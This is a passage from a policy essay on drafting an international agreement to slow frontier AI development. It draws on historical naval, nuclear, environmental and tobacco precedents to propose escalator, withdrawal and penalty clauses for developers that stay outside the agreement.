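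In effect, the draft needs only the United States and China to join before it starts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Other countries therefore matter too, but the draft relies on the two powers to bring them in afterwards.

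The draft's threshold avoids the test ban's mistake of giving 44 states a veto, but it still gives one to each of the two states whose consent is hardest to get. They keep it after the agreement starts, because the Council acts only by consensus. By the reasoning above, these two should have a veto, since neither would accept limits that the other escaped. But the draft has no fallback if either refuses, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

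The appendix describes a slower route, as a scenario and not a recommendation. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration banning certain uses of AI, then exchange confidential information and warn each other before large training runs, and other states would join over time. Members would give up little at each stage, so a small membership would do them little harm. They would need a demanding threshold only when the limits on training began to constrain them.

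A threshold that counts states also works poorly for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which many governments, including China's, do not recognize as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear materials. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States. Drafters could make a similar declaration by Taiwan a condition for entry into force, without counting Taiwan as a member.

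## Writing a clause for when an outsider catches up

Even when enough developers are willing to start an agreement, a cautious one may not sign if it could regret joining a year later. Suppose six of the ten developers hold back and each gets 0.5, with a competitive loss of 0.5 per outsider. If the outsiders' models improve so much that this loss doubles to 1, each member gets 6 − 3.5 − 4 = −1.5. With a 30 percent chance of that happening, a member's expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.1, so none of the six signs. If members may drop their limits when the loss doubles, they get 0 in that case and their expected payoff is 0.35, so all six sign.

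An escalator clause loosens members' limits when an outsider passes a stated point, while the agreement stays in force. A withdrawal clause lets a member leave. Arms negotiators have written both kinds with particular outsiders in mind.

### Three navies, with France and Italy outside

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of Part III, which set the caps. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) explains that the three capped powers added an escalator clause as an afterthought, mainly because rivalry between France and Italy in the Mediterranean was likely to threaten Britain.

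Article 21 in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* let a member exceed its limits if it judged that an outsider's new ships "materially affected" its national security. The member had to tell the others how much it would add and why, but it did not need their consent. Each of them could then make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship.

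Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000. European outsiders had laid down or planned more than 70 submarines, and destroyers were the main defense against them. The United States replied that it would "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons too.

Japan's destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, so the same proportion entitled it to about 28,000 more, but it did not have enough old destroyers to reach that figure. According to the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936), it said it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, although Article 21 allowed increases only in the category the first member had named, which was destroyers. Submarines in the Mediterranean had thus led Japan to plan for more submarines in the Pacific. Together, the three members planned to keep about 107,000 tons that they would otherwise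 have scrapped. The Herald called the clause "an instrument of disquiet".

In December Britain announced that it would use Article 21 again, to keep five cruisers due for scrapping. According to Hansard (1936), the record of debates in Parliament, the minister for the navy, Samuel Hoare, cited the worsening international situation and did not mention any outsider's new ships. The American government said it would not object, and the treaty's limits expired two weeks later. If a member can decide for itself whether a clause has been triggered, it will probably use the clause to do whatever it already wants to do.

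### Bigger guns in 1937, bigger battleships in 1938

Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936, without Japan or Italy. It contained two separate rules about outsiders, and Navy General Board, a naval history site, points out that even authoritative books confuse them.

The simpler rule was automatic, so nobody had to prove or judge anything. In NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, Article 4 limits battleship guns to 14 inches, but raises the limit to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 did not accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan, one of those parties, did not accept it, so the limit rose.

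The date, however, came too late for Britain, which had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before Japan had given its answer. Britain therefore built five battleships with 14-inch guns, while the Americans, on a slightly later schedule, could switch to 16-inch guns. AI developers also commit early, since they reserve computing power months before a training run. An automatic trigger date should fall before members have to place those orders.

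The other rule, Article 25, covered an outsider that authorized, built or bought a ship beyond the treaty's limits. It worked in four steps.

1. A member that wanted to exceed the limits told the others exactly what it proposed and why.
2. The members consulted, with the aim of keeping any departure as small as possible.
3. Three months after the first notice, every member was free to depart from the limits, unless they had agreed otherwise.
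4. A member that did so still had to send the others the details of each new ship before it started building.

In early 1938 the treaty's members heard reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, the treaty's limit. The United States asked Japan about its plans. On 12 February Japan refused to answer, saying that exchanging information would do nothing for fair disarmament while no treaty limited the number of ships (ibiblio reproduces the reply).

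Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan had passed the limits. A few days later, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed telling the other members that Japan's silence left them no choice but to accept the reports. The British and American notes said much the same, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, a newspaper report of 2 April 1938.

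The reports were right and, if anything, understated the ships' size. According to Navy General Board, the British and Americans believed the new ships would be at least 43,000 tons, and the first of them, the *Yamato*, was well above 60,000. But the members acted on a guess, as they will often have to when a treaty requires proof from a secretive outsider.

The members used the three months of consultation to argue about a new limit. The Times, quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*, had hoped that this "breathing space" might make the increase unnecessary, but it didn't, because Japan never gave the assurances. The United States wanted no limit at all. According to Kennedy, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, the British thought any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. The French feared that without a limit, other European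 navies would build bigger battleships and then bigger ships of other kinds.

On 30 June the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. The British minister Duff Cooper told Parliament that this was the lowest figure they could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that other European navies would do the same. Italy, which had not signed the treaty in 1936, accepted the new limit in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

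The clause let the members keep a common limit after an outsider had broken the old one, but it didn't slow the outsider. Japanese naval circles said Japan would have to build bigger ships if the members did, although it was already building them. War in Europe began fourteen months later, so there is little evidence of how long the new limit would have lasted.

### A withdrawal clause written with China in mind

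The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France, which was already testing, and China, which was preparing its first bomb, did not sign it (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*).

The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, called a withdrawal clause "absolutely essential", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. His British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, said at the same meeting that both sides had stated their reservations openly, the Soviet Union about France and the United States about China.

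Harriman and Fisher sent Washington the American draft in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. A member could reconsider its position if another member broke the treaty, or if "any other state" did something that the members had promised not to do. A member doing so had to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice, which counted only if given between 60 and 120 days after the event. That window would have forced a cooling-off period and stopped a member from using an old test as an excuse.

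Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, rejected a withdrawal clause that mentioned nuclear explosions. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* reports his argument that any sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway, and that such a clause would single out a possible violator. Harriman answered that the explosion could come from someone outside the three negotiating countries. He also needed the Senate's approval, and *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20* reports that he insisted senators would want withdrawal tied to a nuclear test. Gromyko then offered the phrase "related to the contents of the treaty".

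The final text, in FCDO (1964), lets a member leave on three months' notice if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have endangered its supreme interests. The clause doesn't mention explosions or outsiders, and it no longer includes the 120-day limit.

China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect. The Americans had wanted the treaty to name such a test as grounds for withdrawal, but nobody withdrew. The treaty stayed in force even though France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

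The members were able to stay in the treaty because it let them go on testing underground and because China was many years behind them. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had also made their support conditional on keeping the country ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly. An AI agreement could similarly let members do useful research during a wait and keep their computing power so that they could resume quickly. But the leading outsiders in AI are months behind, not years, so the test ban's survival is weak evidence that an AI agreement would survive the same shock.

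### A cheat and an outsider in the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Its withdrawal clause used nearly the same words as the test ban's and required six months' notice. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

The official reason was Russian cheating. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of developing a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations too. The NATO allies publicly supported the American finding.

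China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he said the United States would develop such missiles unless both Russia and China agreed to stop. The day after the treaty ended, his defense secretary said he wanted to place the new missiles in Asia.

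The most plausible reading is that China's missiles made the treaty less valuable to Washington, while Russia's alleged violation gave Washington a legal reason to leave and helped win the allies' support. Neither fully explains the timing alone, since the United States had stayed in the treaty while China built missiles for about two decades, and had tolerated Russia's alleged violation for almost five years. A suspicion of cheating that members of an AI agreement would otherwise tolerate may likewise be enough to end the agreement once an outsider is close behind.

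The INF Treaty had no escalator clause, so the United States could only stay or leave. In 1986 the two sides discussed letting each keep 100 warheads outside Europe, before they settled on a worldwide ban. An exemption for Asia might have met the Chinese threat while keeping missiles out of Europe, but it would have been harder to check, because these missiles travel by truck.

### What developers' own policies allow

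AI developers have already written clauses of this kind into their own safety policies, where each company applies them alone.

OpenAI's provision is the closest to a treaty clause. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so a drafter should check whether this wording is still in the framework.

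In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some precautions protect society only if every relevant developer takes them, and that its own decision to adopt them may depend on whether others do. It did not specify what would trigger a relaxation of its precautions, how it would test whether that condition had been met, or how far it might relax them. Google has since revised the framework.

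Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had a provision much like OpenAI's. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the danger. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Otherwise, it would pause if its safeguards fell short.

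Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. Without one, it promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

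That argument is sound for a single company facing a single careless rival, but it causes trouble when several companies reason the same way. Suppose one careless developer has raised the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack to 5 percent, and each of five careful developers would add one percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each can truthfully say that its own addition is small compared with the existing danger, but if all five relax, the chance doubles to 10 percent.

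Critics say that such clauses let one careless rival lower everyone's standard. OpenAI acknowledges this danger in its own text and says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. But that condition only keeps OpenAI above the worst developer. If Google then relaxed its safeguards because OpenAI had, the standard could keep falling.

Anthropic's version avoids part of this problem because the company promises to keep up with competitors' safety work, though that promise requires little if the competitors do little. The version also lets Anthropic judge its own lead. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, told TIME he worried that the danger would rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

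A joint agreement can do better in two ways. Someone other than the company that wants to relax its safety commitments can decide whether an outsider has really caught up, and the members can agree beforehand which duties will never loosen.

### Choosing the trigger and the judge

The naval trigger "in the opinion of that Party" could be stretched to cover almost anything, and the trigger "authorised, constructed or acquired" depended on facts that Japan would not reveal. The automatic rule of 1937 avoided both problems because anyone could see whether Japan had signed. An AI agreement needs a trigger almost as easy to check, and test scores come closest. For example, the clause could apply when the outsiders' best model scores as high as the members' best model from three months earlier.

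The drafters would have to specify the tests and the scoring rule in an annex. Epoch AI's estimate of the same gap rose from four months to six when Epoch changed one statistical rule. A member that wanted more freedom would argue for whichever rule gave the smaller gap. The comparison should also include models that members use only internally, which embedded evaluators can test. Otherwise a member could make the lead look smaller by not releasing its best model.

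Members should not judge whether an outsider has caught up, because they all gain commercially when the limits loosen. The comprehensive test ban offers a partial precedent for naming others in advance. FAS's *Article IX* quotes President Clinton's 1995 statement about when he might use that treaty's withdrawal clause. He named the secretaries of defense and energy as the officials who would have to inform him, and said who would advise them, including the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories. The statement concerned the reliability of America's own weapons, not outsiders, and the president kept the final decision. For AI, members could name three testing bodies, such as AISI, CAISI and an independent institute, and require two of them to agree that an outsider has caught up.

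The testers also need a rule for outsiders that refuse to cooperate, because a closed model may be available only through a paid service, or not at all. In 1938 the members treated silence as proof and happened to be right. A safer rule would let testers use any available evidence but not count a refusal as proof by itself.

A member might also help an outsider catch up, for instance by renting it computing power, and then benefit from the looser limits. Article 18 of the 1936 treaty required members to report promptly any contract for their shipyards to build a warship for an outsider. An equivalent rule for AI would cover arrangements like Alphabet's supply of computing power to Discovery Loop.

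### How much notice members can afford

The lead keeps shrinking while testers confirm the facts and members consult. With o and m again as the outsiders' and members' speeds,

lead left when limits loosen = lead at the trigger − (o − m) × months of delay

The table assumes that the clause triggers at a lead of three months, that outsiders work at full speed, and that the testers take one month to reach a finding.

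| Notice after the finding | Total delay | Lead left if members run at half speed | Lead left if members have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 3 months (1936 treaty, test ban) | 4 months | 1 month | none, outsiders are 1 month ahead |
| 6 months (INF) | 7 months | none, outsiders are half a month ahead | none, outsiders are 4 months ahead |

Battleships took years to build, so a three-month delay did the naval powers little harm. In AI, members could lose their whole lead in that time. A month is probably enough for a consultation if the members have rehearsed it. The lead must also be well above three months when the agreement starts, or the clause will apply almost at once.

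### A response in proportion, and a way back

The follower effect makes it a bad rule for members to speed up until they match an outsider. Suppose outsiders run at three-quarters speed while members run at half. If members speed up to three-quarters, outsiders have newer models to copy and rise to seven-eighths. Members match that too, and within a few rounds everyone is close to full speed.

A clause that eases members' restraint by a fixed step works better. If copying makes up a share f of the lag and members move at a fraction m of full speed, the lead shrinks by (1 − f) × (1 − m) months each month. Halving members' restraint therefore doubles how long the remaining lead lasts, whatever f is. With a two-month lead, members at half speed and no follower effect, outsiders would draw level in four months, or eight if members halved their restraint. A 60-day waiting period would become 30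 days. If the limit were a capability threshold instead, members could raise it to the outsider's measured level and no further, much as the naval treaty powers set a new ceiling on battleships in 1938.

The clause should relax only the limits on speed. The critics' objection is so strong because the developers' own policies loosen safeguards. An outsider that catches up gives members a reason to wait less, but no good reason to guard their models' weights less carefully or dismiss the evaluators.

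Restoring the old limit is the hardest part. The naval limits only ever rose. Article 24 of the 1936 treaty told members to fix a date for restoring limits they had suspended in a war, but Article 25 let departures caused by outsiders last until the treaty expired. If an AI limit returned only once members had regained their old lead, then by the formula above it would never return unless the outsiders slowed down. Even if members dropped every limit and ran at full speed, the lead would stop shrinking but would not grow.

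Any loosening should expire automatically, after six months for example, unless the testers find that the outsider is still within three months. It should also end early if the outsider joins. Members can't undo training they did under the looser limit, so the restored limit can cover only later models.

### A sample clause

The clause below assumes that members have agreed to Amodei's waiting period, set at 60 days.

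**Article 9. Outsiders that catch up**

1. *Trigger.* This article applies when the best model of any non-member scores at least as high, on the tests and by the method in Annex A, as the best model that any member was using three months earlier, whether or not that member had released it.
2. *Finding.* Any member may ask the three testing bodies in Annex B to decide whether paragraph 1 is met. It must ask within 120 days of learning of the non-member's model. The testing bodies publish their decision within 30 days, and two of them must agree. They may use any reliable evidence, but a non-member's refusal to be tested is not proof.
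3. *Consultation.* For 30 days after a positive finding, the members consult on whether a smaller change, or none, would be enough.
4. *Response.* After those 30 days the waiting period falls from 60 days to 30 for every member, unless three-quarters of the members have agreed on a smaller change. No other duty changes. Security, testing, incident reports and the access of embedded evaluators continue in full.
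5. *Help to non-members.* Each member reports within 14 days any contract to supply a non-member with large-scale computing power or model weights. A member that fails to report one keeps the 60-day waiting period.
6. *Return.* The 60-day period returns after 180 days, for models whose training has not begun, unless the testing bodies find that paragraph 1 is still met. It returns after 30 days if the non-member joins this agreement.
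7. *Withdrawal.* If a non-member's best model has scored higher than every member's for 60 days, a member may leave on 90 days' notice, giving its reasons in writing. It remains bound until the notice expires.

The 120-day window comes from the American draft of July 1963, and the consultation from the 1936 treaty with a shorter deadline. Paragraph 7 is slower than paragraph 4 so that members try the smaller change before they leave.

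The figures are guesses that negotiators would have to test. A three-month trigger suits Chinese and open-weight outsiders that trail by four to seven months, though one four months behind could trigger it within a few months of the start. It would not suit an outsider already at the frontier. Meta was about two months behind in April 2026, so if it stayed outside and stayed that close, members could invoke Article 9 on the first day. An escalator clause can't make up for the absence of a developer that close, so drafters should name it in the minimum-participation clause instead.

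## Making it costly to stay outside

An escalator clause protects members from an outsider that catches up, but it gives the outsider no reason to join. In the ten-developer game, with a competitive loss of 0.5, an outsider always gets 7 more by staying out than by joining. With six members it gets 9 outside and 2 inside, and with eight it gets 12 outside and 5 inside. To make joining worthwhile, members need to impose a penalty of more than 7 that ends when the outsider signs.

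Members can also reduce what an outsider gains from their restraint. Suppose customers in members' countries may buy only from developers that respect the same limits, and this halves the competitive loss to 0.25. An agreement then needs only five members, and the advantage of staying out falls from 7 to 4.75. Even with no competitive loss, an outsider would be 2.5 better off, because it benefits from the members' safety without limiting itself. Protecting members' sales therefore makes an agreement easier to start, but bringing in the last few developers also requires a penalty.

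When each member penalizes outsiders separately, the total penalty grows with the membership. Suppose each member's refusal to deal with an outsider lowers that outsider's payoff by 1. With six members, an outsider gets 9 − 6 = 3 by staying out and 2 by joining, so it stays out. With eight members, it gets 12 − 8 = 4 by staying out and 5 by joining, so it joins, and the last developer then joins too. Drafters who rely on such a penalty should therefore set the minimum participation at eight.

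### Trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol penalized countries that did not join by restricting trade with them. Members had to stop importing the controlled gases from non-members within a year of the treaty's taking effect, and a 1990 amendment required them to stop exporting the gases to non-members from 1993. They later banned imports from non-members of listed products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members could exempt a non-member that they found to be complying with the limits, so a country could avoid the penalty without signing.

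Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) shows how a trade ban could produce that result. Once enough countries have joined, a country outside loses more in trade than it saves by not cutting its pollution, so it joins too. If few have joined, the ban is too weak to attract anyone. A minimum-participation clause helps countries reach the necessary number together, because the agreement binds no one until enough have joined.

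Economists and diplomats still dispute how much of the Montreal Protocol's success the trade bans explain. People who credit the bans usually cite South Korea, which exported the kinds of products on the list and joined in 1992. But the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting the gases would benefit the United States by about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, at a cost of about $21 billion, so the country had reason to make the cuts without any threat. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer members had agreed to a fund to cover poorer members' costs.

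The record can't settle the dispute, because members don't have to carry out a threat if it works or if it was never needed. The bans probably mattered most to middle-sized exporters and least to the United States. Leading AI developers are in a different position from the United States in 1988, because each would lose far more from a long delay than it could expect to gain by delaying alone.

### Nordhaus's climate club

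William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed a broader penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Member countries would keep their carbon price at or above an agreed target and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He simulated this in a 15-region model, with target prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

Without a tariff, no club that did much to cut emissions was stable. With a target carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in all or nearly all of the regions. Higher targets were harder to sustain, and at $100 even a 10 percent tariff left some regions outside. A modest penalty can therefore sustain a large agreement if the obligation is moderately expensive, but a very expensive obligation needs a much larger penalty. In an AI safety agreement, the length of the waiting period is comparable to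 the carbon price, so a longer wait may need a larger penalty.

The tariff works partly because members gain from charging it, since large buyers can make foreign sellers lower their prices. That makes the threat believable, unlike a threat to abandon the agreement, which hurts the members who carry it out. The tariff also works because it covers all of an outsider's exports. Nordhaus found that a duty on only the carbon content of imports was too small to change many countries' decisions.

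The same is true of AI. Suppose a country exports $300 billion of goods a year to the members, and $1 billion of AI services. If members banned its AI services, it would lose at most $1 billion a year in sales. A 3 percent tariff on all its exports of goods to them would come to $9 billion. That might be enough to change a government's policy, but a tariff so unrelated to the offense would also be the most likely to start a trade war. Nordhaus assumed in his simulations that outsiders don't retaliate, and he wanted trade law amended to forbid retaliation.

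*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a narrower club. An international body would certify countries, not companies, after checking that their regulators enforce common standards on AI developers. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to them. This would pressure governments to regulate their own reluctant developers, whom other countries can't easily reach. But if the United States and China both stayed out, an import ban would cut members off from nearly all the leading models.

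The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similar measure, a ban on products made with the controlled gases but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible. A customs officer can find the gas in a refrigerator but not in a clean circuit board. Software written with the help of an uncertified model presents a similar problem. An import ban on the models themselves, or on services that run them, would be easier to enforce.

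### Ships in port and models on the European market

MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, requires its members to apply its rules to the ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that those ships receive "no more favourable treatment". An inspector in Rotterdam can therefore hold a tanker with illegal equipment whatever flag it flies. A shipowner gains nothing by registering in a country outside the convention, unless the ship never needs to call at a member's port.

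The European Union's AI Act applies the same principle to AI. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group.

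In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that offers developers a standard way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese labs were not on the first list of signers.

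Although Meta refused to sign, it must still show by some other method that it meets the same duties under the Act, and the Commission has warned that non-signers may face more requests for information. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model. Because the percentage applies to all of a company's sales, the maximum fine is large for a company with other businesses. Three percent of Alibaba's annual sales of roughly $140 billion would be about $4 billion, far more than it could earn from AI in Europe, although collecting the money from a company with few European assets would be difficult.

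Signing the code therefore affects only a developer's paperwork, because the law binds signers and non-signers alike. That removes most of the gain from holding out. But the Act requires safeguards and doesn't slow anyone's training. A waiting period would be much harder to enforce at the point of sale, because European officials would need to know when a developer in California or Hangzhou had begun to use its new model internally.

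An outsider can also leave the market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-and-text models in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Rules on market access put more pressure on developers when the market is larger, so a rule covering both the United States and the EU would have much more force than one covering either alone.

### The cigarette makers that didn't settle

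The closest case among companies is the American tobacco settlement of November 1998. The four largest cigarette makers settled the claims of 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. They accepted limits on advertising and agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, in annual payments that varied with their sales. Manufacturers that hadn't settled didn't have to make these payments, so they could charge lower prices. The parties dealt with this in three connected steps.

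1. If the settling companies' combined market share fell more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, and economists found that the settlement was a significant factor, their payments fell by 3 percent for each further point.
2. A state that passed a model law against non-settling manufacturers, and enforced it diligently, kept its full payment. The cut fell on the other states, which could lose a whole year's money.
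3. The law gave each non-settling manufacturer a choice. It could join the settlement and pay, or deposit a similar amount per cigarette in escrow, where the money would stay for up to 25 years to cover any judgment against it.

If the settling tobacco companies' market share fell by 8 points, the first two points wouldn't count, and the other six would reduce their payments to the states by 18 percent. This gave the states a financial reason to act on a few small cigarette makers they otherwise had little reason to pursue. All 46 states passed the law requiring companies outside the settlement to make a deposit for each pack sold. The deposit was about 19 cents a pack in 1999 and, before adjusting for inflation, about 38 cents from 2007.

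More than 40 smaller manufacturers eventually joined, some attracted by an exemption for those that joined early. But the market share of those that stayed out rose from under 1 percent in 1997 to roughly 8 percent in 2003, largely because of a flaw in the model law. A company that stayed out could reclaim any part of its deposit above what the state would have received if the company had joined. If it sold all its cigarettes in a state entitled to 2 percent of the settlement money, it could reclaim about 98 percent of its deposit. The states had to amend their laws to fix this. The companies that had joined also spent a decade arguing with the states over the payments for 2003, worth more than $1 billion, until arbitrators found in 2013 that six states had not enforced their laws diligently.

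A statute could offer frontier AI developers the same choice. Each would either accept the 60-day waiting period or deposit the same share of its sales that the wait costs members. If the wait costs members 5 percent of their annual sales, an outsider with annual sales of $10 billion would deposit $500 million. The money would be available to people the outsider's models harmed, and the outsider would get the rest back after a fixed period. To avoid the states' mistake, the law would count nationwide sales, including those of affiliates and resellers.

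The deposits need legislation. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed between themselves to refuse business to a developer that wouldn't slow down, they would be organizing a boycott. Subscribers are already suing them over mere endorsements. Small tobacco companies also sued, calling the settlement a cartel, but federal appeals courts upheld the state laws.

### Chip controls and the bills before Congress

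Washington's strongest means of pressuring Chinese labs is the supply of chips, since American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power. In a November essay quoted in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei argued that combining domestic regulation with strong export controls would give "the best of both worlds". He asked Congress to pass three bills.

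| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to catch smuggling |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | let Congress review and block licenses to sell advanced chips to countries such as China |
| MATCH Act | press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China and servicing what it has |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, estimates that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were diverted to China in 2024. It says a chip's location can be verified without changing the hardware or adding a way to switch the chip off remotely.

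FDD Action (2026), another supporter, explains that the AI OVERWATCH Act copies the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would send Congress each proposed license, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. But a president can veto a joint resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a revised version would go further and permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them.

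None of the three had become law by 3 December. Their sponsors want to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Trump would find hard to veto. The House passed its version of that bill in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, while the Senate couldn't agree to begin debate. The Senate's draft contains all three measures, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November, and the leaders of both parties in the House have since backed adding chip restrictions to the final text. The White House opposed the bills in August, according to Semafor. By November it was suggesting changes but had not endorsed them. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy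 group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65 percent.

The bills gained support from allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and large Nvidia customer, helped get restricted chips to China. Existing policy had also been loosening. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, as Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centers.

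If the controls work, they could give members much more time. In its essay on 2028, Anthropic estimates that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If members moved at half speed and there were no follower effect, that lead would last 24 to 48 months, while the present lead of about seven months would last 14.

But in their present form, chip controls can't bring anyone into an agreement. Alibaba can't get Nvidia's best chips by accepting a waiting period. In the game, a penalty of 8 that applies either way leaves the outsider with 9 − 8 = 1 if it stays out and 2 − 8 = −6 if it joins, so it still prefers to stay out by 7. Amodei treats the controls as a way to create bargaining power for later. According to the Indian Express, he argued in September that a wider lead over the next three to five years could give both countries more room to negotiate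 limits. To use that power, Washington would have to be able to relax the controls for a lab that accepted the limits and let inspectors confirm it. A permanent ban written into statute would make such an offer much harder.

### Which lever reaches which outsider

| Lever | Large American rivals | New American entrants | Chinese labs | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | no | no | yes, by slowing their training | only those abroad, and only before they publish |
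| Conditions on sale, as in the AI Act | yes | yes, once they sell | only on what they sell there | mainly companies that host the model |
| Deposits on sales | yes | yes, once they sell | only on local sales | little, since they sell little |
| Certification of countries | only if their country is uncertified | only if their country is uncertified | yes, through their government | only through products that officials can trace |
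| Members refusing access to their models | little | some | some, though resellers get around it | some, though resellers get around it |

No single measure covers every outsider. Meta is probably the biggest threat to members' sales, and conditions on sale would affect it, but chip controls don't. Chip controls do affect DeepSeek, but conditions on sale would not. A law that used only chip controls would therefore not protect American labs from the outsiders most likely to take their customers.

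Most of these measures don't work on published weights because they act on a seller, a sale or a shipment. In January 2025 the Italian data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download and run the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, and an American company could host it. Fining DeepSeek would not delete any of those copies, and, as Anthropic points out, any safeguards the developer built in can be removed from them.

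DeepSeek also loses little when a government closes a market to it, because developers earn little from models they give away. A cigarette maker that gave away its cigarettes to avoid the escrow law would soon go bankrupt, but a Chinese tech giant with other income, or a lab with a patient owner, can keep publishing models for years.

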